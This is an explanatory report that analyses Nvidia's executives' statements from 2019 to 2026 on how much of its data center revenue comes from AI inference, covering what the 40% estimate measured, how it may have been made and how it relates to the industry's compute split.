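# Nvidia's statements on how much of its data center revenue comes from inference

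## Nvidia's data center revenue and the two main uses of its chips

In February 2024 Colette Kress, chief financial officer of the American chip company Nvidia, told investors that the company estimated about 40% of its data center revenue over the past year was for AI inference, which means running models that have already been trained. Researchers who study the AI industry also cite the figure, because few companies publish how they divide their computing between training models and running them. Nvidia sells to most of the large AI developers, so the figure seems to reflect the industry as a whole, though how well it does so depends partly on what the 40% is a percentage of.

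### Training, inference and other work

A current AI model is a very large set of numbers, called parameters, and a procedure for combining them with an input. Training is the computation that sets or adjusts those parameters. For a language model, software takes a batch of text, has the model predict each next word, and measures how far off the predictions were. It then works backwards through the model to find how much each parameter contributed to the error, adjusts every parameter slightly, and starts on the next batch.

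A large model needs an enormous number of such steps. In the shareholder letter accompanying its fiscal 2024 annual report, Nvidia (2024) said that training a GPT model with 1.8 trillion parameters would take about three months on some 8,000 of its Hopper-generation chips, drawing 15 megawatts. The same job took 25,000 chips and three to five months with the previous generation.

Inference is running a trained model to produce outputs. When someone types a question into a chatbot, the model's parameters don't change. The software runs the question through the model to get a word or part of one, adds it to the text, and runs the longer text through again until the answer is complete. One answer takes a tiny fraction of the computing used in training, but a popular service has to keep producing answers for as long as it operates. Recommender systems, which pick the products, posts, videos or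 advertisements a user sees, also perform inference each time they use a trained model to score what the user might click on.

Nvidia's main product is the graphics processing unit, or GPU, which the company first developed for video games. A GPU has thousands of small computing cores that work in parallel. Both training and inference consist largely of multiplying big grids of numbers, and that work splits easily across many cores. Training runs the model forwards, as inference does, and then adds the backward calculation and the update, so a GPU equipped for training can also do inference.

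Training and inference put different demands on a data center. Large training runs need thousands of GPUs constantly exchanging results, while a chatbot needs to reply quickly to many unrelated users. Nvidia tunes software and some products for each job, and during fiscal 2024 it launched what it called AI inference platforms. But those platforms included Hopper processors, which customers also used for training. In the shareholder letter that described the platforms, Jensen Huang, then chief executive, introduced the next generation, Blackwell, and advertised both 30 times faster inference and 4 times faster training. Buyers can switch these chips between training and inference after the sale, which complicates sorting sales by use.

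Some of the work in data centers is neither training nor inference. In the press release for its February 2024 results, Nvidia (2024) quoted Huang as naming data processing, alongside training and inference, as a source of demand. Data processing includes cleaning, sorting and reformatting large sets of records. Some of it prepares material for AI, and Huang wrote in his letter that processing data before and after the AI step can often take up half of the total workload. He gave no source for that claim, which is also a sales argument. Scientists also use Nvidia's data center products to simulate molecules and forecast the climate, and some companies use them to run graphics-heavy virtual desktops. So if inference accounts for 40% of data center revenue, the remaining 60% is not all from training.

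### What counts as data center revenue

Data center revenue comes from Nvidia's sales of processors, systems, networking and related software and services for data centers. The processors are GPUs, the more general-purpose CPUs, and DPUs, which handle the movement of data. Customers usually get them as modules or as parts of complete systems. One Blackwell system, the GB200 NVL72, fills a rack and joins 36 units, each with two GPUs and a CPU, so that they work as a single giant GPU.

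Networking means the adapters, cables and switches that connect such machines. Nvidia also sells software licenses and a cloud service, DGX Cloud, which lets customers use its infrastructure and software without owning the machines. Nvidia's *Form 10-K* (2025), the annual report for the following year, describes the business in much the same way.

The 40% is a share of all data center revenue, including revenue from cables and software, not just GPUs. A network switch does no training or inference of its own, so dividing that total by use means counting the switch's revenue under whichever use the machines around it serve.

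Nvidia's data center revenue excludes sales of some hardware used for AI. People run models on gaming PCs with Nvidia graphics cards, which Nvidia counts as gaming revenue. Nvidia has also described a system for self-driving cars in which carmakers train the driving models on data center hardware and then run them on a computer in the vehicle. The training hardware counts as data center revenue and the car's computer as automotive revenue, so the inference share of data center revenue leaves out inference done in the car.

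Data center revenue is easy to confuse with the revenue of Compute & Networking, one of Nvidia's two business segments. In fiscal 2024, the segment brought in $47.4 billion and data centers brought in $47.5 billion, but the two totals cover different products. Compute & Networking includes automated-driving and robotics platforms, while the other segment, Graphics, includes some data center software.

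The largest buyers are the hyperscalers, the few companies that run the biggest cloud and consumer internet data centers. Large cloud providers accounted for more than half of data center revenue in the last quarter of fiscal 2024, according to Nvidia's *CFO Commentary on Fourth Quarter and Fiscal 2024 Results*, and they bought both for their own work and for customers who rent from them. Since May 2026 Nvidia has divided its data center revenue by type of customer. Smaller cloud companies such as CoreWeave specialize in renting out GPUs. Enterprises, notably carmakers, banks and healthcare companies, also buy the chips, as do governments. Huang's letter lists Canada, France, India, Singapore and Japan among the countries seeking their own AI computing capacity.

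Many of these buyers never deal with Nvidia directly. They buy through Nvidia's direct customers, which include server makers, system integrators and distributors. In its fiscal 2024 report, Nvidia estimated that one unnamed company, buying mainly through such intermediaries, accounted for about 19% of total revenue. Nvidia therefore had to estimate even its biggest end customer's purchases. It was further removed from how that customer used the chips, and further still if the customer was a cloud provider renting them to others who decided what to run.

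Nvidia books the revenue from a product when control of it passes to the customer. Suppose a server maker takes delivery of a thousand GPUs in January 2024 and builds them into servers for a cloud company, which starts using them in April. All of Nvidia's revenue from those GPUs belongs to the fiscal year that ended in January, before anyone used them for training or inference. The GPUs may then be used for years. In February 2023, Nvidia raised its estimate of the useful life of most of its own servers from three years to four or five. For cloud services, Nvidia instead spreads subscription revenue over the contract and books usage-based revenue as customers use the service.

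Data center revenue mostly reflects purchases in a given period. The compute split, meaning how the computing that companies perform divides between training, inference and other work, depends instead on all the chips in use at the time, including those from earlier years and other manufacturers.

### The fiscal calendar

Nvidia's fiscal year ends on the last Sunday in January and is numbered for the calendar year in which it ends. Fiscal 2024 ran from January 30, 2023 to January 28, 2024, so it fell almost entirely in calendar 2023. Mistaking it for calendar 2024 shifts the dates by about eleven months, which matters because Nvidia's data center revenue more than doubled in the following fiscal year.

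Nvidia's fiscal quarters end in late April, July, October and January, and the company reports each one some weeks later. Kress and others sometimes refer to the trailing four quarters, meaning the latest quarter and the three before it. When Nvidia reports its fourth quarter in February, the trailing four quarters are the fiscal year. At any other time they span two fiscal years, so a percentage of trailing four-quarter revenue is not strictly comparable with a percentage of fiscal-year revenue.

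### Where Nvidia published the estimate

Nvidia reports to investors in several forms, which do not all carry the same weight. The most formal is the annual report on Form 10-K, which it files with the Securities and Exchange Commission, the US markets regulator. The report contains financial statements audited by the accounting firm PricewaterhouseCoopers, as well as much material outside those statements, including management's discussion of the year's results. For each of the first three quarters, Nvidia files a Form 10-Q, whose financial statements have not had a full audit.

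Alongside its results, Nvidia issues a press release and a few pages of written commentary by its chief financial officer. It submits both to the regulator as attachments to a Form 8-K. In its *Form 8-K* (2024), dated February 21, 2024, Nvidia specified that it was "furnishing" the two documents and not "filing" them. Section 18 of the Securities Exchange Act makes companies liable to investors who relied on misleading statements in filed documents. It does not cover furnished documents, though general rules against fraud still apply to them.

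The earnings call comes last. Executives read prepared remarks, which differ from the written commentary, and then take questions from analysts. In the transcript of Nvidia's *NVDA Q1 2026 Earnings Call* (2025), for instance, the host refers listeners to the commentary on the company's website before Kress gives a separate account of the quarter.

Nvidia estimated in its Form 10-K for fiscal 2024 that approximately 40% of that year's data center revenue was for AI inference. The estimate appears in a paragraph of data center highlights in management's discussion, which is outside the audited financial statements.

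Nvidia has to estimate how much of its inventory it will fail to sell, and that estimate affects its reported profit. Its auditor, PricewaterhouseCoopers, tested how management arrived at the estimate, checked the data, and compared the assumptions about future demand with past results and outside market information. Nvidia's estimate of the inference share does not affect the accounts, and the auditor's report describes no such procedures for it.

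Nvidia's written commentary of February 2024 credited the growth in data center revenue to Hopper processors "used for the training and inference" of language models, recommender systems and other generative AI, and to networking equipment. It did not divide the revenue between training and inference, and neither did the press release of the same day. Nvidia thus left the estimate out of the documents it prepared specifically to explain its results, but included it in the longer and more formal annual report. The reason is not clear. Its inclusion in the 10-K does show that Nvidia was willing to put the number in a filing, which an offhand answer to an analyst would not show.

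### How large the revenue is

Data center revenue has grown so much since the estimate that the percentage should now be given with its date. The annual figures below come from Nvidia's February 2024 8-K and its results from February 2025 (Nvidia, 2025) and February 2026 (Nvidia, 2026). The last row shows the quarter reported on November 17, 2026. By then, Kress was interim chief executive as well as chief financial officer.

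| Period | End of period | Data center revenue | Nvidia's total revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fiscal 2024 | January 28, 2024 | $47.5 billion | $60.9 billion |
| Fiscal 2025 | January 26, 2025 | $115.2 billion | $130.5 billion |
| Fiscal 2026 | January 25, 2026 | $193.7 billion | $215.9 billion |
| Third quarter of fiscal 2027 (three months) | October 25, 2026 | $107.6 billion | $115.8 billion |

The February 2024 estimate of 40% applies to the revenue in the first row and comes to about $19 billion. Nvidia's data center revenue was more than five times that amount in the three months to October 2026 alone.

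## The February 2024 estimate of about 40%

Kress gave the estimate on Nvidia's earnings call of February 21, 2024, which covered the last quarter of fiscal 2024 and the full year. She had just said that customers used Nvidia's data center products for training, inference, data processing and other jobs that run on CUDA, the company's software for programming GPUs. "We estimate in the past year," she continued, "approximately 40% of data center revenue was for AI inference" (Rev, *Nvidia Q4 2023 Earnings Conference Call Transcript*, 2024). She then turned to the industries that were buying the products, without elaborating on the estimate.

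### Kress's wording and the arithmetic

Kress said "we estimate" when she gave the figure of about 40%, but not when she gave the year's data center revenue of $47.5 billion, which comes from Nvidia's accounts. She used the phrase once more in her prepared remarks, to say that the automotive industry contributed more than $1 billion to data center revenue, including revenue from chips that carmakers used through a cloud provider. Both estimates depend on who used the chips and for what, which Nvidia can't determine from an invoice to a server maker.

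Nvidia specified in its annual report that "in the past year" meant fiscal 2024. Data center sales grew quickly that year, reaching $14.5 billion in the third quarter and $18.4 billion in the fourth, and those two quarters brought in more than two thirds of the year's data center revenue. The 40% therefore mostly describes what customers bought between August 2023 and January 2024. Kress gave no quarterly shares, and the fraction could have risen or fallen during the year.

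Nvidia gave no margin of error to go with "approximately." Its estimate of 40% works out to $19.0 billion of the $47.5 billion in data center revenue for fiscal 2024. If the true share was between 35% and 45%, which seems a fair reading of the word, inference brought in between $16.6 billion and $21.4 billion. Unless the estimate was badly off, Nvidia made more from inference in fiscal 2024 than the $15.0 billion its whole data center business brought in the year before.

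The vaguest part of the estimate is "for AI inference", which could refer to what customers were using the chips for or what they had bought them for. Kress gave the estimate less than four weeks after the fiscal year ended, and some of the hardware Nvidia sold in January was almost certainly not running yet. For those sales, at least, the estimate must be based on what the buyers intended.

Huang, then chief executive, repeated the number about 25 minutes later, when Toshiya Hari of Goldman Sachs asked how Huang's expectations for the data center business had changed. Huang replied that Nvidia's chips were doing inference almost every time someone used ChatGPT or the image generator Midjourney. "The inference part of our business has grown tremendously," he said. "We estimate about 40%." "Our business" is less specific than Kress's "data center revenue." Forty percent of Nvidia's total revenue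 that year would be $24.4 billion, over $5 billion more than 40% of its data center revenue. Kress's version matches the annual report and is the one to use.

### Joe Moore's question and Huang's answer

The next analyst, Joe Moore of Morgan Stanley, said of the estimate, "That's a bigger number than I expected." He asked what the number had been a year before and how much of the growth in inference came from large language models. He also asked how Nvidia was measuring inference's share, since he assumed that customers in some cases used the same GPUs for training and inference, and how reliable the measurement was.

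Without a figure for the year before, the February estimate doesn't show whether customers were shifting their spending towards running models. If inference had accounted for 20% of data center revenue in fiscal 2023, inference revenue would have grown more than sixfold, from $3.0 billion to $19.0 billion, and spending would have been shifting that way. If the share had already been 40%, inference revenue would have roughly tripled, from $6.0 billion, but so would the rest of data center revenue, and there would have been no shift.

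"The estimate is probably understated," Huang told Moore, "but we estimated it." He then discussed the recommender system, which he called "the single largest software engine on the planet." Companies used to run these systems on CPUs, he said, but had recently moved to deep learning, which needs GPUs. By his account, every step now used GPUs. They process embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent users and items, and find the items whose numbers are closest to a given user's. They then re-rank those items and generate additional information to show with them.

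He finished with generative services, naming ChatGPT, Midjourney and the image tools of Getty and Adobe, and said none of them had existed a year earlier. That was an exaggeration, because ChatGPT and Midjourney both opened to the public in 2022.

Huang did not tell Moore how Nvidia measured the share, what the earlier figure was, or how much of the growth came from language models. He indicated that the estimate was more likely too low than too high, but gave no range.

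Huang's reason for thinking the estimate was too low is also weaker than it sounds. If recommender systems have moved to GPUs, inference is probably a large part of Nvidia's sales. But the estimate would be too low only if Nvidia's staff had missed some of that work, and Huang didn't say they had. He also had an interest in a high number, because investors tend to welcome a large inference share. A customer that has finished training a model may not need more chips for a while, whereas a service needs more as it attracts users. "Probably understated" is best read as the opinion of an executive with that interest, and it isn't a good reason to adjust the 40% upwards.

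### What Nvidia counted as inference

Neither Huang nor Kress defined inference on the call, but Huang's answer makes it fairly clear that the category was broad. He defended the estimate by discussing recommender systems first and then chatbots. The 40% includes software that ranks posts, products and advertisements, a much older business than chatbots and other generative AI, so it doesn't measure demand for generative AI alone.

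That older business may have been a large part of the total. In her prepared remarks, Kress called consumer internet companies one of Nvidia's largest customer categories and said that firms in search, shopping, social media and entertainment were using deep learning for recommendations. She pointed to Meta, which had attributed some of its advertising revenue growth to better predictions. She also mentioned American Express, which used Nvidia's technology to detect fraud. Using a trained model to flag a suspicious card payment is also inference, even though it doesn't generate text.

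Neither executive said how the $19.0 billion was split among these uses. If generative AI accounted for half, it made up 20% of data center revenue, and uses such as recommendations, search and fraud detection made up another 20%. Nothing Kress or Huang said on the call rules out a much higher or lower share.

Even under a broad definition of inference, only part of the revenue from recommender systems is inference revenue, because their owners also have to train them. A social media company with 10,000 GPUs for recommendations might use some to update the model and the rest to serve it. To estimate an inference share, Nvidia would have had to divide that company's purchases somehow, just as it would for a chatbot developer.

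### Earlier statements, from 2019

Nvidia had described its inference revenue to investors before, but much more vaguely. In AllMind's *NVDA Q1 2020 Earnings Call* (2019), from May 2019, Kress said the contribution of inference to data center revenue was "now well into the double-digit percent." In AllMind's *NVDA Q3 2020 Earnings Call* (2019), from that November, she called it "a solid double-digit percentage" and said inference revenue had more than doubled in a year. Data center revenue had fallen 8% over the same period, so the inference share must have more than doubled too. "Double-digit" could mean anything from 10% up, and Kress was describing single quarters. Data center revenue was $726 million in the quarter covered by the November call, so 10% would be about $73 million.

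These statements don't include the fiscal 2023 figure that Moore wanted, but they show that the "recent migration" Huang described in his 2024 answer had been under way for more than four years. In November 2019, Huang told analysts that recommender systems based on deep learning were appearing around the world for the first time, and gave this as a reason for the growth in inference.

The 2019 calls also suggest that Nvidia could have roughly estimated its inference revenue from T4 sales. At the time, it sold the V100 data center GPU mainly for training and the smaller T4 mainly for inference. Huang said in November that Nvidia had just shipped more T4s than V100s for the first time, and that "most of the T4s are driven by inference." Neither executive said that the company had used this method.

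### How Nvidia could have made the 2024 estimate

By fiscal 2024 that method would no longer have worked well. Kress said on the February call that the Hopper architecture, along with InfiniBand networking, accounted for the vast majority of revenue. Customers used Hopper chips for both training and inference, so products aimed only at inference are very unlikely to have brought in 40% of the total.

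Moore got a fuller answer twelve days after the call, when he interviewed Kress at Morgan Stanley's technology conference on March 4. He told her that investors had asked him about the 40% more than anything else in the results, and that people at cloud companies used the same GPUs for training and inference and weren't sure how much of the work was inference. According to Longport's *Demand explosion! NVIDIA chips out of stock* (2024), a Chinese version of the interview translated back into English, Kress replied that Nvidia knew its largest systems and worked closely with its customers' engineers. To make the estimate, she said, Nvidia had consulted the engineers, studied its projects with many customers, and sorted them by use case. AkhenOsiris, a stock market commentator who posted notes on the session in English, recorded a similar explanation. Kress again stressed recommendation engines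 and search, and acknowledged that many customers were still building their language models.

Nvidia outlined a plausible method for its estimate. On the February call, Huang had said that large Nvidia teams worked directly with the cloud providers' engineers. A company that helps install a cluster of thousands of GPUs will usually know whether the customer will use it to train a language model or serve advertisements.

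However, Kress didn't explain how Nvidia got from projects to dollars. She didn't say how many projects it had studied, how much of the $47.5 billion they represented, or how the staff treated a project that involved both training and inference. The discussion of those gaps below is conjecture, because Nvidia has not confirmed how it filled them.

Sorting by use case works best when each cluster has one job. Suppose a customer has 10,000 GPUs that spend 70% of their time on training and 30% on inference. If Nvidia's staff put the whole project under its main use, they would count all 10,000 as training and miss 3,000 GPUs' worth of inference. A cluster used mostly for inference would produce the opposite error. Over many customers such errors might cancel out, but if most mixed clusters leaned towards training, the estimate would be too low. That would fit Huang's remark about understatement,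 though he gave a different reason.

Nvidia's staff could have avoided the problem by asking customers how they split their time between training and inference, but the cloud employees who spoke to Moore didn't know. Staff could also have relied on customers' plans, which would cover chips that were not yet running. Kress told another analyst in February that cloud providers worked out in advance which new clusters they would need and discussed their expected demand with Nvidia. But plans can change before the hardware arrives, and customers may later move a training cluster to inference, a possibility that C.J. Muse of Cantor Fitzgerald raised on the same call.

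It is even harder to estimate how rented chips are used. Huang said that Nvidia often brought AI developers to the cloud providers itself, so it knew some of the providers' tenants. For the rest, it would have had to guess or assume that they resembled the customers it knew. It would have had to do the same for smaller buyers, whose projects its engineers were less likely to have worked on.

Even if Nvidia knew exactly how customers used their GPUs, it would still have had to decide how to divide its networking revenue between training and inference. Kress put networking revenue at an annual rate of more than $13 billion in the fourth quarter, which is over $3.2 billion for the quarter, or nearly a fifth of data center revenue. Large training runs depend heavily on fast connections between GPUs. If Nvidia divided all revenue in proportion to GPU use, it would have credited inference with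 some equipment that customers bought mainly for training, making the estimate too high.

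## What Nvidia said from May 2024 to November 2026

Kress updated the estimate twice in 2024. On the May 22 earnings call, she said that inference drove "about 40%" of data center revenue over the trailing four quarters. On August 28, she said "more than 40%", again over the trailing four quarters. Nvidia's executives have often discussed inference since then, but in other units, and their later percentages can't be added to the series.

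### The two updates of 2024

In February Kress described the revenue as "for AI inference", and in May she said that inference "drove" it. The two phrases probably mean the same thing, and there is no sign that Nvidia had changed its method. Read strictly, though, "drove" could also cover equipment that customers bought because of inference but also used for other work.

The four quarters covered by the May statement ended one quarter later than fiscal 2024. They excluded the quarter that ended in April 2023, when data center revenue was $4.3 billion, and included the quarter that ended in April 2024, when it was $22.6 billion. This raised the four-quarter total from $47.5 billion to $65.8 billion. The August statement moved the period forward another quarter, dropping a quarter with $10.3 billion in revenue and adding one with $26.3 billion.

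| Date of statement | Four quarters ending | Data center revenue | Inference share | Implied inference revenue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| February 21, 2024 | January 28, 2024 | $47.5 billion | approximately 40% | about $19.0 billion |
| May 22, 2024 | April 28, 2024 | $65.8 billion | about 40% | about $26.3 billion |
| August 28, 2024 | July 28, 2024 | $81.8 billion | more than 40% | more than $32.7 billion |

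On these figures, Nvidia's inference revenue over four quarters grew by roughly 70% in half a year. The inference share hardly changed because the rest of its data center revenue grew nearly as fast.

The February and May statements cover overlapping periods, so Kress could truthfully have said "about 40%" both times even if the share in the newest quarter was quite different. Three of the four quarters in the May statement were also in the February one, and they account for about two thirds of the $65.8 billion.

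Inference could have made up as little as 27% or so of the newest quarter's revenue if "about" 40% meant anything from 37.5% to 42.5% in both February and May. This assumes that inference made up 40%, or $1.7 billion, of the quarter that dropped out of the window. The newest quarter's share is lowest if the true figure was 42.5% in February and 37.5% in May. Inference revenue would then have been $20.2 billion in fiscal 2024, including $18.5 billion from the three quarters that stayed in the window. The May total would have been $24.7 billion, so the newest quarter would have contributed $6.2 billion.

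If the rounding went the other way, fiscal 2024 would have had $17.8 billion of inference revenue, with $16.1 billion of it still in the window. The May total would be $28.0 billion, which would leave $11.9 billion for the newest quarter, or about 53%.

The inference share for February to April 2024 could therefore have been anywhere from about 27% to 53%. Both ends are unlikely, because Nvidia would have had to round by the full amount in opposite directions three months apart. A share near 40% is the simplest reading. The assumption about the dropped quarter matters little because that quarter was small. Assuming its share was 20% instead of 40% lowers both ends by about four percentage points.

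The share probably rose between May and August, as the August wording suggests, but "about 40%" in May could have meant 41% or 42%, in which case "more than 40%" might describe no change. If the four-quarter share rose, the share in the newest quarter must have risen more, because that quarter made up less than a third of the total. For example, if the four-quarter share went from exactly 40% in May to 42% in August, the newest quarter's share would have been about 46%, assuming again that the dropped quarter stood at 40%.

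### February 2025: a share of compute

On the earnings call of February 26, 2025, an analyst asked Huang, the chief executive, about the blurring line between training and inference. Some newer training methods have a model produce many answers and learn from the better ones, so running the model becomes part of training it. Huang replied that "the vast majority of our compute today is actually inference."

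Kress's August estimate was about revenue and Huang's statement was about compute, so together they don't show that inference grew from a little over 40% to perhaps 80% in six months. Huang didn't explain what he meant by "our compute," which could have been Nvidia's own data centers, every Nvidia chip then in use, or only the chips Nvidia was selling at the time. He gave no number and no period beyond "today."

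Inference's share of compute can rise without any change in its share of Nvidia's revenue. Suppose a cloud company bought 1,000 GPUs in 2023 to train a model and moved them all to inference in 2025. If Nvidia sorted its sales by customers' projects, as Kress had described, it would have counted the 2023 revenue as training. The move would raise inference's share of compute but not its share of revenue, because Nvidia would earn nothing more from those chips.

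Huang's remark would also be hard to reconcile with the earlier estimates if it were about a year's revenue. Nvidia's data center business brought in $48.9 billion in the first half of fiscal 2025 and $66.3 billion in the second. If the inference share was around 40% in the first half, it could not have exceeded about 75% for the year, even if all second-half revenue had come from inference. For inference to make up half of the year's revenue, its second-half share would have had to be about 57%, which is possible but isn't something Huang said.

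The remark is still some evidence that inference had become the main use of Nvidia's chips by early 2025, at least in its chief executive's opinion, but it isn't an update of the 40% figure.

### March 2026: a 60/40 split by customer

In March 2026, at GTC, its annual developer conference, Nvidia said that AI is now defined by inference. It also gave a 60/40 split by customer. Neither number is an inference share, but the 40% can be confused with the 40% figure that investors and researchers remember from 2024.

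### The reporting categories of May 2026

Two months later, Nvidia made the division by customer a regular part of its results. On the May 20 call, recorded in Nvidia's *Q1 2027 Earnings Call* (2026), Kress, then chief financial officer, introduced what she called a new reporting framework. Its two main parts are Data Center and Edge Computing, which covers devices such as PCs, game consoles, robots and cars. Nvidia now divides Data Center into Hyperscale, meaning the public clouds and the largest consumer internet companies, and ACIE, which stands for AI clouds, industrial and enterprise. Kress said Nvidia had also posted the breakdown for the past nine quarters on its website.

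In the quarter that ended in April 2026, Hyperscale brought in $38 billion and ACIE $37 billion. Kress also divided the same $75 billion by product, into $60 billion for computing and $15 billion for networking. In her prepared remarks, she attributed part of the growth to an "inflection in inference demand", but she did not give inference's share of revenue there, and neither she nor Huang gave it when answering analysts.

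Joe Moore, the Morgan Stanley analyst who had pressed Huang on the 40% in 2024, opened the questions by asking why Nvidia had changed its categories. Huang said that Nvidia wanted investors to understand the business better, and that AI had become too diverse for a simple description. Models work on language, proteins or physics, and they run in public clouds, factories or national computing centers. Regulation and security rules also affect who may operate them. He called Hyperscale and ACIE, together with the edge devices, "the simplest way of understanding our business."

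His practical argument was that there are only five or six hyperscalers, while the rest of the market has some 250,000 companies, which Nvidia has to sell to in a different way. Hyperscalers can design chips and assemble data centers themselves, whereas most ACIE customers want a complete system.

When Ben Reitzes of Melius Research asked whether Nvidia could outgrow the hyperscalers' capital spending, Huang said that it should, and cited the new categories to explain why. He said ACIE customers were adding demand that investors tended to overlook, and that Nvidia had few competitors in that segment. The categories give investors real information, but they also draw attention to the half of the business where rival chips are less of a threat.

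Neither Hyperscale nor ACIE revenue can be used as a measure of training or inference. Hyperscalers train their own models, rank posts and advertisements, and rent GPUs to others. Kress named the move of search, advertising and recommender systems from CPUs to GPUs as one of two main reasons for the growth in AI infrastructure, so these older kinds of inference still mattered in 2026. AI clouds, which are in ACIE, rent to developers who do both training and inference. Huang said that Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, was getting Nvidia capacity through Microsoft's and Amazon's clouds and through CoreWeave. Nvidia would count the first two under Hyperscale and CoreWeave under ACIE, whether Anthropic used the chips for training or inference.

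The boundary between the categories has apparently moved as well. On the call of August 26, 2026, Kress reported $49 billion for Hyperscale and $40 billion for ACIE, according to Nvidia's *Q2 2027 Earnings Call* (2026). Those amounts are 29% and 8% higher than the May figures, but she said that Hyperscale had grown 13% from the previous quarter and ACIE 25%.

Fortune (2026) gives more exact August figures of $48.7 billion for Hyperscale and $40.3 billion for ACIE. Based on Kress's growth rates, the previous quarter's figures would have been about $43 billion and $32 billion. The total is still $75 billion, so Nvidia seems to have moved about $5 billion of revenue from ACIE to Hyperscale between the two calls. In August, Kress did not mention a change. Comparisons of the categories over time are therefore safer with figures that Nvidia published together.

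Kress said that some hyperscalers were renting capacity from the smaller AI clouds to supplement their own, so part of the computing behind ACIE revenue serves hyperscalers. The customer categories therefore reflect who buys or operates the equipment more than who uses it.

### Inference share and share of the inference market

In May 2026, C.J. Muse of Cantor Fitzgerald asked Huang how Vera Rubin, the generation of chips after Blackwell, would affect Nvidia's share of the inference market. Huang replied, "We're gaining share in inference." He was comparing Nvidia with its competitors, not describing how much of its data center revenue comes from inference.

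Inference's share of Nvidia's data center revenue and Nvidia's share of the inference market can move in opposite directions. In a hypothetical year, Nvidia has $100 billion of data center revenue, including $40 billion from inference, and customers spend $80 billion on inference hardware from all suppliers. Inference makes up 40% of Nvidia's data center revenue, and Nvidia has 50% of the inference market. The next year, Nvidia's data center revenue doubles to $200 billion, including $60 billion from inference, and customers spend $100 billion on inference hardware. Nvidia's share of the inference market rises to 60%, while inference falls to 30% of its data center revenue.

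Huang's stated reasons were also about competition. He said that more companies were developing leading models and that Nvidia had begun supplying Anthropic on a large scale, after previously having almost none of its business. If Anthropic uses the new chips for training as well as inference, Nvidia's share of the inference market can grow without inference becoming a larger share of Nvidia's revenue.

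Huang then said of inference in the ACIE data centers, "100% of that, the vast majority of that is NVIDIA." This was again a claim about market share. It also shows how loosely he used "vast majority", the phrase from February 2025, since he spoke as though it were interchangeable with 100%.

On the same call, Timothy Arcuri of UBS asked about LPX, an Nvidia system for producing answers very quickly, and recalled that Huang had put it at about 20% of the market. Huang said the figure was "a lot less than 20%" at the time but might reach that level someday. He was referring to premium services that need unusually fast answers, which are only part of inference, so the figure is not inference's total share.

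### August 2026: the same system for every phase

Muse asked again in August, telling Huang that there was "tremendous investor focus on your inference market share." Huang gave no figure for Nvidia's market share or for inference's share of its data center revenue. He described four phases in the life of an AI model: preparing data, pretraining, post-training and "agentic inference", in which a model works through a task in many steps. He said Nvidia's advantage was "one fungible system" that customers could use for all four.

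That is a reasonable sales argument. Huang estimated that a one-gigawatt data center cost about $60 billion, and a buyer spending that much will want equipment that can do more than one job. That flexibility also makes sales even harder to sort by use. Nvidia has not said whether this is why it stopped giving estimates, and it may have found other numbers more useful.

LPX sales would also give a poor estimate of Nvidia's inference revenue, even though the system is specifically for inference. Kress said that volume shipments would start later that quarter, and Huang expected most data centers to use only Vera Rubin, which handles both training and inference.

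Nvidia still gave percentages for parts of its business. Kress expected Vera Rubin to account for about 20% of data center revenue in the following quarter. She also expected AI labs that Nvidia was helping to finance to contribute roughly a quarter of Nvidia's business the next year. For on-premises equipment sold to particular industries, she gave revenue over the trailing 12 months, the same period as in the 2024 estimates, including $8 billion from the automotive industry. These figures divide the business by product or customer, which is easier to establish than how the equipment is used.

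### November 2026 and the last estimate

Huang's resignation as president and chief executive became public on November 12, 2026. Nvidia's board chair, Harvey Jones, told investors that it followed the disclosure of personal behavior inconsistent with the company's code of conduct, as Kerravala (2026) reports in *What we learned from Nvidia's first earnings call without Jensen Huang*. Kress, who had presented all three numerical estimates of the inference share, became interim chief executive and remained chief financial officer.

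Kress stressed continuity on the November 17 earnings call, her first in both roles. Kerravala notes that Nvidia raised its forecast of revenue growth in fiscal 2028 from about 70% to 75%. Nvidia led that day's press release with total revenue, data center revenue and the first shipments of the Vera Rubin system. No inference share from the call has been found.

The last numerical estimate found is from August 28, 2024, when Kress said that inference made up "more than 40%" of data center revenue over the four quarters that ended that July. Neither she nor Huang gave a newer estimate on the May and August 2026 calls. An executive may have given a later one on another call or at an investor conference without it being widely noticed.

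| Date | Speaker | Statement | What it measures | Period |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| February 21, 2024 | Kress | "approximately 40%" for inference | Share of data center revenue | Fiscal 2024 |
| May 22, 2024 | Kress | "about 40%" | Share of data center revenue | Four quarters to April 28, 2024 |
| August 28, 2024 | Kress | "more than 40%" | Share of data center revenue | Four quarters to July 28, 2024 |
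| February 26, 2025 | Huang | "the vast majority of our compute" | Share of compute, undefined | "Today" |
| March 2026 | Nvidia, at GTC | 60/40 split | Division by customer | As of March 2026 |
| May 20, 2026 | Kress | Hyperscale $38 billion, ACIE $37 billion | Data center revenue by type of customer | Quarter to April 2026 |
| May 20, 2026 | Huang | "gaining share in inference" | Nvidia's share of the inference market | 2026, no figure |
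| August 26, 2026 | Kress | Hyperscale $49 billion, ACIE $40 billion | Data center revenue by type of customer | Quarter to July 2026 |

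## Can the figure stand for the industry's compute split?

Nvidia's 40% figure has two advantages as a guide to how the AI industry divides its computing. First, Nvidia supplies more AI computing than its main competitors combined. Voronoi's *Ranked*, a chart of five chip suppliers, gives Nvidia about 65.5% of the capacity they shipped in the last quarter of 2025. Second, there are few large buyers. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI computing capacity at that time, according to Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI chips and data centers. If Nvidia's engineers know how a few large customers use its chips, they know about a large part of the market.

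Other data on the split is also limited. OpenAI is the only leading AI developer to have published its total computing capacity over several years, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). Its figures are in gigawatts of electrical power and don't show how much went to training or inference.

### Dollars and computing

Nvidia's estimate is a share of revenue, and a dollar doesn't always buy the same amount of computing. Suppose a company spends $60 million on training equipment and $40 million on inference equipment. If the training equipment costs 25% more per unit of computing, because it needs faster networking, inference makes up about 45% of the computing bought. If the inference equipment costs 25% more instead, inference makes up about 35%.

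Customers could pay more per unit of compute for either training or inference. In the quarter that ended in April 2024, networking brought in $3.2 billion of Nvidia's $22.6 billion in data center revenue, and training clusters probably accounted for a disproportionate share of that networking revenue. But some inference equipment is expensive for what it produces. In the *Q2 FY2027 · Earnings Call Transcript* (2026), Huang said that adding LPX, Nvidia's system for very fast answers, would lower throughput and raise the cost of each token (a word or part of a word). He expected customers to use it for services they could sell at a high price.

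For fiscal 2024 the distortion was probably modest, because most of the revenue came from Hopper equipment that was used for both training and inference. Even a 25% difference in price would change the 40% figure by only about five percentage points.

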